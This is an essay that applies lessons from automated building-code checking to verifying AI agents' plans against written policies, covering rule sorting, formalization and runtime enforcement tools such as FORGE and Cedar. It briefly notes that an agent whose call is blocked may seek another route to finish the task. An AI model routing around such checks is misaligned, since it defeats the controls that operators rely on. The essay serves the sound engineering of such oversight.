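# What decades of automated building-code checking teach about verifying AI agents' plans

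## Background: how computers check building designs, and what an agent's plan is

Automated compliance checking is the use of software to decide whether a design or an action satisfies written rules. The field mostly developed around buildings. Since the 1960s, researchers, software firms and governments have tried to make computers check building designs against regulations. *The promise of automated compliance checking* (Amor and Dimyadi, 2021) described half a century of work and some commercially viable tools. But *The Role of Machine Learning in Automated Code Checking* (Alnuzha and Bloch, 2025) found that checking a design against every applicable rule was still manual and time-consuming, and that a comprehensive automatic system was still "a distant goal".

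The same job now arises with AI agents, which pursue a task by choosing actions and carrying them out through software tools. A company that lets an agent cancel flights or edit medical records usually has rules about when the agent may do so, and wants software to enforce them. People have been trying to automate building-code checks for decades, long enough to show where such projects stall.

### Regulations, plan review and the digital model

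Building regulations set legal minimums for matters such as fire safety, structural stability, access and energy use. Some state a required result without specifying how to achieve it. For example, the 2025 version of the Approved Document from Singapore's Building and Construction Authority (BCA) requires a staircase to give "a safe and suitable passage for movement of people". It also lists solutions that count as meeting this requirement, including a staircase width of at least 1,000 mm and risers (the vertical faces of the steps) no higher than 175 mm.

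Plan review is the official audit of a design against these rules before the authority approves it. Traditionally, a reviewer reads the drawings alongside the regulations. Dimyadi and Amor (2013) point out in *Automated Building Code Compliance Checking* that checking continues after this review: inspectors look at components before and after installation, owners face regular audits while the building is in use, and demolition must also meet compliance requirements.

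Drawings are hard for a computer to check because a stair on paper is just a row of parallel lines, which the reader has to recognize as a stair. A building information model (BIM) is a digital model made of typed objects, such as walls, doors and spaces, each with properties and relations to other objects. In a BIM, the stair is an object of type "stair" that belongs to a storey. Design programs store their models in different ways, so the industry exchanges them in an open data format, the Industry Foundation Classes (IFC), which is also an ISO standard. Most research on checkers since 2000 assumes an IFC model as input.

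### The four steps, and a clause about handrails

In *Automatic rule-based checking of building designs*, Eastman, Lee and colleagues (2009) compared five large industrial checking efforts and divided the checking process into four stages: interpreting the rules, preparing the building model, executing the checks and reporting the results. Later work has mostly kept these stages.

BCA's document requires a handrail, on one side or both, for "the flight of any staircase with more than 5 steps". It exempts stairs in plant rooms, in the production areas of industrial buildings, and in houses built for the owner's own use.

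*Interpreting the rules* means turning this text into conditions that a program can test. Even a clause this simple leaves two questions open. The first is whether the limit applies to the whole staircase or to each flight. A staircase with two flights of four steps, separated by a landing, needs a handrail only if the limit applies to the whole staircase. The second is whether to count risers or treads as steps. A flight with six risers has only five treads, because the upper floor serves as the last one, so at that size the answer depends on which the checker counts. The 2005 code from Canada's National Research Council (NRC) avoids this second problem by specifying risers in a similar exemption, which allows up to two for interior stairs serving a single dwelling and up to three for certain exterior stairs. An experienced reviewer in Singapore presumably knows how the clause is applied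 there, but the program's author has to find out.

Solihin and Eastman (2016) report in *A Knowledge Representation Approach in BIM Rule Requirement Analysis* that interpreting a rule took up to 30% of the time needed to implement it on Singapore's national checking system. Analysts interviewed the owners of each rule and wrote down the implicit assumptions and exceptions, often with diagrams. The developers who wrote the code had not taken part in those conversations, and Solihin and Eastman report many cases where meaning was lost.

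*Preparing the model* means extracting every fact the rule needs from it. Here the checker needs to know how many steps there are, whether there is a handrail, and whether that handrail runs along this flight. It also needs to know what kind of room the stair is in and who the house was built for, though the last fact can't be derived from the geometry. When a fact is missing from the model but implied by it, software can sometimes derive it, which is called semantic enrichment.

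*Executing the checks* means running each rule on every object to which it applies. The verdict is usually pass or fail, but a well-designed checker also returns "unknown" when the facts needed to decide are missing. *Reporting* then gives people a list of the objects that failed, ideally with reasons. A designer who disagrees with a result can raise it with the reviewer.

### From decision tables to language models

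Solihin and Eastman date the start of the research to 1966, when the American engineer Steven Fenves proposed writing structural codes as decision tables. A decision table lists the conditions that matter, then gives one column to each combination of answers, with the outcome at the bottom. Written this way, and reading the limit as one on the whole staircase, the Singapore clause would look like this (a dash means that the answer makes no difference):

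| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is the stair in an exempt place? | yes | no | no | no |
| Does it have more than 5 steps? | – | no | yes | yes |
| Is there a handrail on at least one side? | – | – | yes | no |
| Verdict | pass | pass | pass | fail |

These tables are useful because anyone can see whether one leaves out a combination. In 1969 Fenves and two colleagues put the specification of the American Institute of Steel Construction into a network of such tables, which served as a design tool for at least 15 years, according to Dimyadi and Amor. The method suits a steel specification because the specification is already close to a calculation procedure. In 1984 the US National Bureau of Standards introduced SASE (Standards Analysis, Synthesis and Expression), a system for creating and maintaining the tables and the structure of the standard around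 them. One program built on SASE, a tool for bridge designers, asked the user for missing data.

Expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as rules and use them to draw conclusions, were prominent in the 1980s and 1990s. Researchers in Australia, New Zealand and the United States wrote them for fire safety, insulation, earthquake loads and many other subjects. At least one, BCAider, was sold commercially from 1991 to 2005; it checked designs against the Building Code of Australia. Their common weakness was that people had to revise the rules by hand whenever the regulations changed.

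After 2000 the checkers moved to IFC models. Solibri Model Checker, from Finland, began as a tool for finding faults in building models and grew into a rule checker, and Singapore switched its national system from two-dimensional plans to IFC in 2002. The move to IFC improved the second step a good deal but helped less with the first. Dimyadi and Amor surveyed the tools in 2013 and found that even the commercial ones still had hard-coded rules and depended on their developers to update them.

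Researchers have since turned to machine learning, mainly to extract rules from the text of regulations. Of the 71 publications that Alnuzha and Bloch reviewed, over 60% dealt with interpreting regulations. They considered the methods promising but held back by ambiguous legal language and a shortage of training examples. Their review appeared in January 2025, so it is weak evidence of what current language models can do. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) attempted the same task for agents in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*. They had a language model write machine-readable rules from a policy document, a second program check the syntax and look for contradictions, and other language models judge whether the rules still meant what the document meant.

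### What an agent does, and what its plan is

An agent here is a language model with a set of tools. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model, at each step, either calls a tool or replies to the user in text. Whatever the tool returns goes into the model's context and influences what it does next. A tool call is a named function with arguments, such as `cancel_ticket(user, ticket)` for an airline's agent. The trace is the record of everything the agent has done and observed so far, including the user's messages.

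A plan is the sequence of actions an agent proposes, before or while it carries them out. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) writes a plan as π = (a₁, a₂, …, aₙ), where each action aᵢ comes from the agent's set of tools and a state of the world precedes each action. A safety property φ is a formula about the sequence of actions and states. The checker must determine whether π ⊨ φ, which means that the trace the plan produces satisfies the formula.

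The policy is the set of rules that the agent's actions must satisfy. It corresponds to the building code, but often nobody has written it down, whereas building checkers have always had a written code to work from. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks (standard test sets) for the security and safety of agents and found that 49 state no requirements at all. The agent is expected to know what is acceptable. These benchmarks may not be representative of companies, which have more reason to write their rules down.

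One policy that does exist covers a hospital-records agent from MedAgentBench, a benchmark that tests how well agents work with electronic medical records. The agent can look up a patient's data and write to the record, for instance to order a medication. MedAgentBench has no safety rules of its own, so Hong and colleagues created a synthetic policy of 88 requirements. They had a language model draft 50 of them. The other 38 came from an automated hazard analysis, which produced 5,138 candidates that they sampled, merged and split. They concede that a real hospital might want different rules.

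Rule 5.1 of the policy requires confirmation before the agent writes to a record. Stated roughly as a property of a trace, the rule is that for every action aᵢ that is a write, the user has confirmed that write at some point before aᵢ. A checker can test this because the trace contains both the write and the user's reply. Hong and colleagues make the same point about a similar rule for in-car voice assistants. A checker that looks only at the current tool call cannot tell whether the user agreed, because the function and arguments are the same either way.

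As with the stairs, this requires interpretation. If the agent lists three changes and the doctor answers "yes", that could count as one confirmation or three. If the agent then corrects a dose before writing, the earlier "yes" may no longer count.

Mondl and colleagues encoded the policy and replayed recorded runs of the agent against it. Rule 5.1 fired 416 times. Only one other rule fired as often, the one requiring the agent to restate which patient it is dealing with before it writes. It is hard to tell from the count how many of these writes a hospital would have objected to, because the people who wrote the benchmark's tasks did not have such a rule in mind.

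### The four steps for an agent

With these terms in place, each step of the building process has a counterpart:

| Step | Building design | Agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interpret the rules | Turn clauses of the code into conditions on objects | Turn the policy into conditions on tool calls and traces |
| Prepare the model | Extract or derive facts about stairs, rooms and uses | Collect the trace, the arguments of the proposed call and the relevant state of the records |
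| Execute the checks | Run each rule on each object it applies to | Run each rule on each proposed call, or on a whole plan |
| Report | List what failed, for the designer and the reviewer | Allow the call, block it or ask a person |

The first row is a good fit because an agent's policy and a building code are both texts with conditions, exemptions and undefined words.

The second row, preparation, is easier to overlook. Dantas and colleagues divide the work on agents into specification, verification and enforcement, which correspond to interpreting, executing and (loosely) reporting. They have no separate stage for preparation. Their definition of a safety property assumes that someone can derive the basic facts ("the user has confirmed this write") from the sequence of actions and states. Mondl and colleagues come closer, with a layer that reads the tool definitions and determines which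 kinds of things a rule may mention. This defines what a fact would look like, but someone still has to establish it in each run. In building-code checking, missing information in the building models has been one of the most persistent obstacles, and Alnuzha and Bloch found that people still mostly fill it in by hand.

The third row shows a difference in timing. A building design is complete and doesn't change during review, but an agent often picks its next action only after seeing the result of the last one. The full plan may therefore not exist until the task is over, and by then the write has already changed the record. Dantas and colleagues accordingly allow for checks before, during and after execution. These checks are not interchangeable, because one made in advance lacks facts that the agent has yet to discover, and one made afterwards can only find damage already done.

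The two kinds of checker differ most in the last row. A building checker reports its findings to people, who can overrule it, so a false alarm wastes some of their time and may cause an argument. An agent's checker typically enforces its result automatically. If it blocks a call, the agent receives an error message, which Hong and colleagues regard as useful feedback, and may look for another way to finish the task. A designer whose plan fails a check also looks for another way, but on paper, where a second mistake harms nobody.

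So it is unclear which lessons from checking building designs apply to checking a plan of action. The lessons about reading rules seem likely to apply, since the texts are so similar. It has yet to be shown that the lessons that relied on a finished design and a patient reviewer do too.

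## Sorting rules by whether a machine can check them

A rulebook usually contains some rules that only require comparing two numbers and others that need an experienced person to apply them. The builder of a checker needs to sort the rules before encoding any of them, because the mix determines how much the software can cover and how much work people will still have. According to Solihin and Eastman, analysts for Singapore's national checking system wrote a document for each rule that included an early assessment of its difficulty.

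Without such a survey, a team can easily misjudge its progress. Solihin and Eastman note that the first phase of a checking project usually involves mostly simpler rules, and in 2016 they thought it too early to see how a new Korean system would scale beyond that phase. A team can't tell how long the harder rules will take from how quickly it encoded the easy ones.

### Four classes of difficulty

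*Classification of rules for automated BIM rule checking development* (Solihin and Eastman, 2015) divides building rules into four classes according to the data a program needs to check them.

Class 1 covers rules that need only one or a few facts, all explicitly recorded in the building model. *Assessing the Viability of LLM Agents for Generating Reusable Compliance Checking Functions* (Fuchs, Hellin and Borrmann, 2026) gives an example from US accessibility standards: stair risers must be between 100 and 180 mm high. If the model contains the riser height, the program only has to compare numbers.

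In Class 2, the program first has to derive a value or relation from the data in the model. *Automated compliance checking in healthcare building design* (Soliman-Junior, Tzortzopoulos and colleagues, 2021) cites UK guidance on the size of children's play areas in clinics. The designer takes 10% of the places in the main waiting area as the number of children and allows 2 m² for each, with space for at least three. A waiting area with 60 places therefore needs a play area of 12 m². With 20 places, the percentage alone would give 4 m², but the three-child minimum raises this to 6 m².

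Checking class 3 rules requires extra geometry or a simulation. For example, the US standards require a wheelchair turning space at least 1,525 mm across. A building model doesn't normally contain this space, so the program has to work out which parts of the floor are free and search for a spot where a circle of that size fits.

For Class 4 rules, the designer has to supply a "proof of solution", a demonstration that the design achieves the required result. Singapore's requirement that a staircase give safe and suitable passage probably belongs in this class when a designer departs from the listed dimensions, because no single measurement can show whether an unusual stair is safe.

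An airline's agent has rules at the first three levels. A checker can enforce the rule against canceling a flight that has already departed by reading the booking. Blocking every other tool until the user has logged in requires the checker to derive the login status from the trace. Keeping other passengers' data away from the agent is harder, because the checker has to track where each piece of information came from, and an ordinary trace doesn't record that. A rule at the fourth level might require the agent to show that its plan serves the customer's interests, and it is hard to see what proof a program could check.

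A rule's class depends on the available data as well as on the rule itself. Fuchs and colleagues point out that rules in Classes 1 and 2 can be as hard to check as those in higher classes when the building model lacks the property they refer to. If nobody entered the riser height, for example, the program has to measure it from the shape of the stair. Hong and colleagues found the same problem in an airline agent whose cancellation tool took only a ticket number, so a checker could not identify the user making the request. After they added the user's number as a second argument, checking ownership took a single comparison. Whoever sorts the rules therefore needs to consult the building models, or the agent's tool definitions and records, as well as the rules.

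### How many rules fall into each class

Soliman-Junior and colleagues split five documents that govern the design of health buildings in the UK into 3,816 single requirements. They could rewrite 1,801 of these as logical statements, and they classified only those. Of the 1,801, 94% fell into Class 1, 5% into Class 2, 1% into Class 3 and none into Class 4.

Class 1's 94% share makes automation look more promising than it is, because it counts only the requirements that had already passed the first test. Class 1 makes up only 44% of all 3,816 requirements. The method probably also explains why Class 4 is empty. A requirement that calls for a demonstrated result is hard to rewrite as a logical statement, so it would have dropped out before classification.

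Even the first test was rather lenient. One Class 1 requirement is that movement-detected lighting "should be considered in toilets and washrooms". A program can look for the sensors, but a designer who considered them and decided against them has still met the requirement.

Whether a requirement contained a number did not reliably show whether a machine could check it. Nearly all the quantitative requirements (97%) were objective, but so were 26% of the qualitative ones, such as a rule against adjoining doors between examination rooms. Sorting requirements by whether they contain numbers will therefore leave people a good deal of checking that a machine could do.

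One of the five documents, on primary and community care, contains 782 requirements. Soliman-Junior and colleagues could rewrite 419 of these as logical statements, but found that Solibri, a commercial program, could check only 221, or 28% of the total, because its ready-made rule templates did not fit the others.

### Where the 53% figure comes from

The 2,015 requirements that failed the first test are 53% of the sample, but other papers now present this figure as a fact about building rules in general. *Using Machine Learning for Automated Detection of Ambiguity in Building Requirements* (Zhang and Ma, 2023) credits the figure to Soliman-Junior and colleagues but restates it as the share of building rules that can be ambiguous. The abstract of *Unpacking Ambiguity in Building Requirements to Support Automated Compliance Checking*, also from 2023, describes "the remaining 53% of building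 requirements" as rules that people must check manually. It doesn't mention the sample, though the paper's reference list includes the 2021 study.

The five documents are a small sample, about 5% of the UK framework for health buildings, and the researchers chose them because people involved in designing primary care buildings thought them the most relevant. Four are health-service guidance. The fifth, a building regulation on access to buildings, supplied 456 requirements, or 12% of the total. Almost half of the requirements came from one document on clinical rooms. Most requirements in that document and the one on primary care could become logical statements, but fewer than 40% of those in the other three combined could. A different selection of documents could easily have put the overall share at 35% or 65%.

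The figure also doesn't measure how much people have to check by hand. The Solibri test comes closer to measuring that. It left 72% of the primary care document for people to check, although the share the researchers could not rewrite was only 46%.

Zhang and Ma judged 237 of 464 sentences (51%) ambiguous. This gives only limited support to the older figure, because they took their sentences from two documents in the same series of health guidance, one of which was in the earlier sample. Neither study is much use for estimating what share of a fire code or a structural code a machine could check.

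### What New Zealand managed to encode

Dimyadi, Fernando and colleagues (2020), in *Computerising the New Zealand Building Code for Automated Compliance Audit*, went beyond classifying rules and encoded them. New Zealand's code is performance-based, meaning it states only the required result, as Singapore's clause on safe staircases does. Separate documents called Acceptable Solutions give specifications that count as compliance, and Verification Methods give calculations and tests that also count. The authority has to accept a design that demonstrably follows them.

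In six months, six experts translated 20 Acceptable Solutions and two Verification Methods into 10,729 rules, although they often translated the same text differently. The rules represent about 80% of the prescriptive text in those documents. Some of the rest was in drawings, which were often hard to turn into rules, and some depended on human judgement.

The team then tried some of the rules on a building model. Only about half could run without further human input. Multiplying the two shares gives a rough estimate of what the system could check by itself:

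0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40, or about 40% of the prescriptive text.

This estimate assumes that the rules in the trial were typical of all 10,729 and that the rules are spread evenly over the text. Dimyadi and colleagues call their tests preliminary. The share would be lower for the whole code, because the 22 documents belong to only four of its seven groups of technical clauses, the team picked them mainly for their step-by-step requirements, and the count excludes the performance requirements themselves.

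The 80% factor reflects how the documents are written, while the 50% factor came mainly from a building model with too little detail. A more detailed model could therefore bring the 40% closer to 80% without any change to the rules. The team left the question of how much extra information that would take to another case study.

New Zealand's 80% is well above the 47% of requirements that passed the first test in the UK. Most of the gap probably comes from differences between the documents, since an Acceptable Solution is a specification and much of the UK health guidance is advice. The units also differ, because the New Zealand team measured text and the UK team counted requirements.

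### What agents' policies contain

Most agents don't have rules to sort yet. Hong and colleagues found that 49 of 80 benchmarks state no requirements and another 19 give only goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe" without explaining the word. Seven (9%) contain rules that someone could verify against the agent's actions, and the remaining five benchmarks were unclear. Of the seven, two have rules for single tasks only. The other five have rules for the agent as a whole, and all of them test agents with a narrow job, such as customer service. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents had any such rules.

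Hong and colleagues first planned to reconstruct the missing rules for 20 narrow benchmarks from the behaviour each rewards. They gave up, partly because the tasks contradicted one another. In a benchmark for sales software, one task requires the agent to refuse, on privacy grounds, to judge whether a lead is qualified, while another requires it to answer almost the same question. Encoding New Zealand's building code revealed similar conflicts, where following the Acceptable Solution for one clause sometimes meant violating the Acceptable Solution for another.

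They then sorted three policies by hand: one for an airline agent, one for an in-car voice assistant, and the synthetic hospital policy. The hospital policy shows how much depends on the denominator. Of its 88 rules, 31 were out of scope, either because they only gave information, because no action of the agent could satisfy them, or because the language model that drafted them had invented something the tools could not do. Of the other 57, the researchers judged that ordinary program code could enforce 34. They coded 23. One of the remaining 11 was already part of the benchmark, and ten needed medical knowledge that an expert could have listed but the team did not have. So the hand-coded checks covered 26% of the policy, 40% of the rules in scope or 68% of the enforceable ones, and all three figures are correct. (Mondl and colleagues later encoded more of the same policy automatically.)

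| Rulebook | What the researchers counted | Could become a check | Ran as a check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five UK health-building documents | 3,816 requirements | 47% | not tested as a whole |
| One of the five, on primary care | 782 requirements | 54% | 28% |
| 22 New Zealand documents | prescriptive text | about 80% | about 40% (estimate) |
| Airline agent | 120 sentences | 35% | 35% |
| In-car assistant | 18 sentences | 94% | 94% |
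| Hospital agent | 88 rules | 39% | 26% |

The airline's share is low because 69 of its 120 sentences were out of scope. Hong and colleagues exclude such sentences from all three policies and find 93 of 126 requirements enforceable, or 74%. They call this a conservative lower bound because other programmers might find ways to enforce more. That seems right for these three policies, but 74% is probably too high for an ordinary company handbook, because they chose two of the policies for being verifiable and asked a language model for verifiable rules when drafting the third.

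One result closely matches the building studies. Of the 93 enforceable requirements, 88 needed only simple checks, such as comparing the arguments of a call with a record. In the UK documents, 99% of the translatable requirements fell into the two easiest classes. Both counts exclude the rules that the researchers could not express, so they are weak evidence about a whole rulebook. But they suggest that once someone has stated a rule precisely and has the facts, running the check is usually the easy part.

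### Why a share of rules is not a share of risk

All these percentages give every rule the same weight. In the UK count, a rule about the preferred maximum number of beds in a room weighs as much as one about the safety of a children's play area.

What matters to the owner of a checker is how much harm it prevents. Suppose that the agent would break rule *i* at a rate *vᵢ*, that each violation does harm *hᵢ*, and that the checker catches a share *dᵢ* of the violations, which is zero for a rule it doesn't test. The share of expected harm prevented is then

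Σ *dᵢvᵢhᵢ* / Σ *vᵢhᵢ*.

A hypothetical hospital policy has ten rules. Nine concern the format of records. An agent breaks each of these 10 times per thousand tasks, and each violation costs $10, for a total of $900 per thousand tasks. The tenth rule concerns drug doses. The agent breaks it once per thousand tasks, at a cost of $100,000. A checker that catches every format violation covers 90% of the rules but prevents less than 1% of the expected harm.

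The real hospital policy has a gap of this kind. Hong and colleagues could not code ten of the enforceable rules for lack of medical knowledge, including rules about the right dosage units for different medications. The dosage rules may well be among the most dangerous to break. The researchers report no violations with the checks switched on, but that result covers only the 23 rules they had coded.

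A low share of machine-checked rules can also make a checker look weaker than it is. Some of the rules that no program could enforce concern tone, such as staying neutral when talking about a patient's care, and breaking one of those will often do little damage. Judging a checker therefore requires looking at which rules are missing as well as how many.

### A procedure for sorting

The evidence supports handling each rule in one of four ways: checking it by machine, checking it after adding facts, sending it to a person, or rewriting it.

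1. Split the text until each line holds one requirement, and set aside lines that require nothing. Some lines bind a different system. A ban on storing personal data permanently, for example, is out of an agent's hands, so it needs an owner elsewhere.
2. Estimate the harm from breaking each rule, and work through the list from the worst down, however hard the first ones look.
3. Decide whether the rule sets a definite condition. Trying it on a few borderline cases is usually enough to find out.
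4. If it does, list every fact the condition needs and look for each one in real models or real traces. If they are all there, a machine can check the rule. If some are missing but someone can derive or collect them, the machine can check it afterwards. If nobody can supply them in a form that a program can use, the rule goes to a person.
5. If the condition isn't definite, ask the rule's owner whether a definite one would serve the same purpose. If so, rewrite the rule. If not, a person has to judge each case.

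Applied to rules from the studies above, the procedure gives results like these:

| Outcome | Building rule | Agent rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Check by machine | Risers between 100 and 180 mm | No cancelling a flight that has already departed |
| Check after adding facts | A wheelchair turning circle fits | Dosage units suit the medication |
| Send to a person | The play area is "safe and secure" | Stay neutral and give no medical judgement |
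| Rewrite | "Adequate" sound insulation between rooms | Offer compensation only on an explicit request |

Rewriting a rule sometimes only requires looking up a limit. Soliman-Junior and colleagues note that another document in the UK framework already gives acceptable sound levels, so the rule on insulation could refer to those. In other cases, rewriting changes what the rule does. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the airline's compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". A program can check that, but a passenger who writes "I want my money back" would get nothing. The airline, rather than the programmer, should decide whether to accept this.

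This outcome is easier to reach for agents than for buildings, because the company that runs an agent has often written the policy and can change it within days, while a software firm can't amend a building code.

Sending a rule to a person is harder for agents than for plan review, which already has a reviewer. An agent has to stop and wait for an answer, so it is very tempting to let a second language model judge instead. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested ten leading language models and five specialised guard models on applying written policies and found them "far from reliable", especially where one rule depended on another. They did better when they judged one rule at a time, as they would after sorting. The test dates from June 2026, and newer models may do better. A model's judgement is probably already good enough for a rule about tone, but the agent should wait for a person where a mistake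 could injure a patient.

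## Translating written rules into executable checks

Once a team knows which rules a machine can check, someone has to write them in a form a program can run. In Singapore, meaning was often lost at this step because the programmers had not heard the rule owners explain what the rules meant. Translation methods differ in speed and cost, but the most important difference is probably whether a rule expert who can't program can spot errors in the translation.

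### Decision tables and hand-written code

A decision table lets its author prove that no combination of answers is missing. The table for Singapore's handrail clause has three yes/no questions, so there are 2³ = 8 possible combinations. A dash in the table means either answer, so case 1 covers four combinations, case 2 covers two, and cases 3 and 4 cover one each. These add up to 8 and no combination falls under two cases, so the table always gives exactly one verdict.

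This proof covers only the questions in the table. If the translator had forgotten the question about exempt places, the other two would give four combinations, and the shorter table would look just as complete. Each added question also doubles the size of the table, so ten questions give 1,024 combinations.

Hard-coding, where a programmer writes each rule directly as code, gives the most freedom. Code can search a floor plan for enough space to turn a wheelchair, a check that is hard to reduce to a few yes/no questions. Alnuzha and Bloch credit Solibri with an extensive rule library and sophisticated checks, but they call its procedure a "black box". Users can't read the rules or fully follow their logic, so even a building official who would recognize a misreading of the regulations can't look for one in the code.

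### RASE and LegalRuleML

RASE is a way of marking up the text of a regulation so that software can extract the logic. The name stands for requirement, applicability, selection and exception. Hjelseth and Nisbet (2011), in *Capturing Normative Constraints by Use of the Semantic Mark-up RASE Methodology*, have a subject expert highlight each phrase according to its role:

- A *requirement* is what must be the case, usually signalled by "shall" or "must".
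- An *applicability* narrows the scope, as "external" does in "external windows".
- A *selection* widens the scope by listing alternatives, such as pedestrians and wheelchair users.
- An *exception* is anything that means "unless".

The expert then breaks each phrase into an object, a property, a comparison and a target value, for example "ramp, width, at least, 1.8 m". Software combines the phrases into a statement that every object in the building must satisfy. An object satisfies it if it falls outside the scope, qualifies for the exception or meets the requirement.

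One of their examples is a Norwegian standard on access routes. One sentence limits the slope to 1:20, and the next allows up to 1:12 for distances under 3 m. The second sentence is an exception to the first, though it doesn't use the word "unless", and it sets its own limit. A 5 m ramp at 1:15 therefore fails, a 2 m ramp at 1:15 passes, and a 2 m ramp at 1:10 fails.

*Exploring Semantic Based Model Checking* (Hjelseth and Nisbet, 2010) called this approach "soft coding". The expert needs no programming, and each piece of logic stays attached to the words it came from. Software can also turn the logic back into prose for the expert to compare with the original. The method has since become more formal. *Presentations of RASE Knowledge Mark-up* (Nisbet, Ma and Aksenova, 2022) describes a defined mark-up for text and tables that is compatible with HTML. In *Semantic rules for generating SPARQL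 from semantic mark-up*, Nisbet and Zhang convert marked-up documents into SPARQL, a database query language. They point out that people can then review the captured rules separately from the software that runs them.

Marking up a badly drafted clause with RASE tends to expose its imprecision but can't remove it. Hjelseth and Nisbet then redraft the clause to match its intention and mark up the new version, so the change is visible in the text. A programmer who settled the same question in code would leave no trace of it there. If redrafting doesn't give a trustworthy result, Hjelseth and Nisbet leave the clause to a professional.

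LegalRuleML is an open standard for writing legal rules in a machine-readable form. Alnuzha and Bloch report that Dimyadi and Amor proposed it for building regulations, together with flowcharts for the individual compliance checks. An encoder can link each formal rule to its source clause and record the rule's jurisdiction, the authority behind it and the dates when it applies. The format can also hold several incompatible interpretations of one clause and provides a way to choose among them by context. For example, it could hold both readings of Singapore's limit, as applying to a flight or to a whole staircase.

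Somebody still has to write the logic. *RAWE*, which presents a web editor for legal rules, notes that earlier tools began with an engineer's reinterpretation of the legal text. Linking a rule to its source text makes that reinterpretation easier to review, but a rule can link to the right passage and still be wrong.

### A clause that creates no duty

The difficulty of translating even a short sentence shows in this one: "Handrails are not required for any staircase having not more than 5 risers." It resembles the Singapore clause from the background section but has the form of an exemption. In RASE, capital letters mark whole clauses and small letters mark phrases:

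```
<E>Handrails are not required for any <a>staircase</a>
   having <a>not more than 5 risers</a>.</E>
```

As logic, for every staircase *s*:

risers(*s*) ≤ 5 → *s* does not need a handrail.

The mark-up contains no requirement, and Hjelseth and Nisbet insist on at least one in every check. A staircase with 12 risers and no handrail shows why. The condition is false, so nothing follows from the sentence, and a program that contains only this rule cannot fail this staircase or any other.

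Exempting staircases with five or fewer risers from needing handrails doesn't mean that staircases with more risers need them. Similarly, if children under five travel free, older children don't necessarily have to pay, because another rule may let them travel free too. The duty to install handrails has to come from another clause, which codes often put in a separate sentence or even a separate section.

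Singapore's code has such a clause. According to the Building and Construction Authority's *Compiled Amendments to the Approved Document 1 March 2024* (2024), a staircase must have "handrails or guides to assist movement". A translator who had only reversed the exemption would have missed the guides, and the checker would fail a long staircase that complies by having guides instead of handrails. The same amendments added a cross-reference from this clause to paragraph E.3.6.1, in the detailed part on handrails, and classed the addition as an editorial change. It probably is editorial for a reviewer who knows the document, but a translator may depend on the cross-reference to find the rest of the rule.

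If the exemption belonged to this duty, the two would form a single check:

```
<R>A <a>staircase</a> must have
   <r>handrails or guides to assist movement</r>.
   <E>Handrails are not required for any <a>staircase</a>
      having <a>not more than 5 risers</a>.</E></R>
```

A staircase *s* passes if and only if

risers(*s*) ≤ 5 or *s* has a handrail or *s* has a guide.

Now a staircase with six risers and neither a handrail nor a guide fails, and one with five passes. This version still assumes that the exemption removes the whole requirement. Read strictly, the exemption covers only handrails, so a short staircase would still need a guide. Probably nobody meant that, but the translator should ask.

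A translator can also apply the exemption too broadly. The Building and Construction Authority's *Understanding the Approved Document* separately requires a handrail to be between 800 and 1,000 mm above the pitch line, which runs along the edges of the steps. As worded, this rule covers any handrail, including an optional one on a staircase with four risers. If the translator applies the exemption to all the handrail rules, the checker will pass a handrail at 600 mm on that staircase.

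### Software that does the translating

Marking up a whole building code by hand takes a long time, so researchers have tried to make software extract the logic. *Invariant Signature, Logic Reasoning, and Semantic Natural Language Processing (NLP)-Based Automated Building* (Wu, Xue and Zhang, 2023) describes a program that labels each word in a sentence with its grammatical role and compares the sentence with hand-made patterns. For instance, "minimum" before "clearance" means the clearance must be at least the stated value. The program then produces rules in Prolog, a programming language based on logic.

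The original system had 306 patterns, and extending it to two more chapters of a building code took another 64. Wu and colleagues take the falling number of new patterns as a sign that the set will eventually be nearly complete. That may be right for chapters with similar wording, but Wu and colleagues attempted only quantitative requirements.

Their rules still contained mistakes, which people who understood both construction rules and logic programming had to fix by hand. Some problems were unrelated to the regulation. For example, "exit" ends a program in the version of Prolog they used, so a rule about exits has to use a slightly different name. Still, correcting a draft is less work than writing every rule from scratch, and fixed patterns make the same mistake each time, so it is easier to find.

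Language models can turn almost any sentence into a formal rule or checking code without needing patterns. But their mistakes are less regular than those of pattern-based translation, and a wrong rule usually looks as tidy as a correct one. Most recent work on agents uses language models to translate the rules and a formal language to control what happens afterwards.

### Datalog, Cedar and Lean

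Before an agent's written policy can stop a tool call, someone has to translate the text into a formal rule, and software has to apply that rule. Datalog, Cedar and Lean all give guarantees about how the rule is applied, but none guarantees that the translation is correct.

**Datalog** is a database query language whose rules derive new facts from recorded ones. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, use it in a tool called FORGE, which intercepts an agent's actions before they take effect. One of their rules is:

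```
Deny(a) :- ProtectedAPICall(a), not HasApproval(a).
```

The part after `:-` is the condition. The rule blocks action *a* if it calls a protected service with no recorded approval. Evaluating such rules on a finite set of facts always ends and gives the same result.

FORGE guarantees that an action never runs if the policy denies it, provided that every relevant action passes through the monitor and the facts supplied to the policy are accurate. Palumbo and colleagues also assume that the policy matches what the user wants. They state that when a language model has translated the policy from text, the translation "carries no formal guarantee".

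In FORGE, a denial overrides a permission, and a default applies if the policy derives neither. This matters for exemptions. Suppose that a translator writes the handrail exemption as a permission for short staircases. On its own, it leaves every longer staircase to the default. If the translator then adds the duty as a separate denial, a short staircase without a handrail gets both verdicts, the denial wins and the exemption has no effect. The exemption has to go inside the denial:

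```
Deny(s) :- Staircase(s), Risers(s, n), n > 5,
           not Handrail(s), not Guide(s).
```

**Cedar** is an open-source language from Amazon Web Services for authorization, or deciding who may do what to which resource. Mondl and colleagues used it for the hospital policy. Their policy starts with a rule that permits everything, followed by rules that forbid particular calls. A forbidding rule always overrides a permitting one. The engine runs outside the language model, so no prompt can override a rule, and it blocks the call if an error occurs.

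Cedar's tools check the generated rules for syntax errors and contradictions, and check that each rule refers to tools and fields that exist and has some effect. The language model that wrote the rules gets up to three more attempts to fix any problems found. A language model also compares the rules with the policy document, which Cedar's tools don't do, and another reviews that comparison. Mondl and colleagues used the same model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) for both roles, so both may well make the same misreading.

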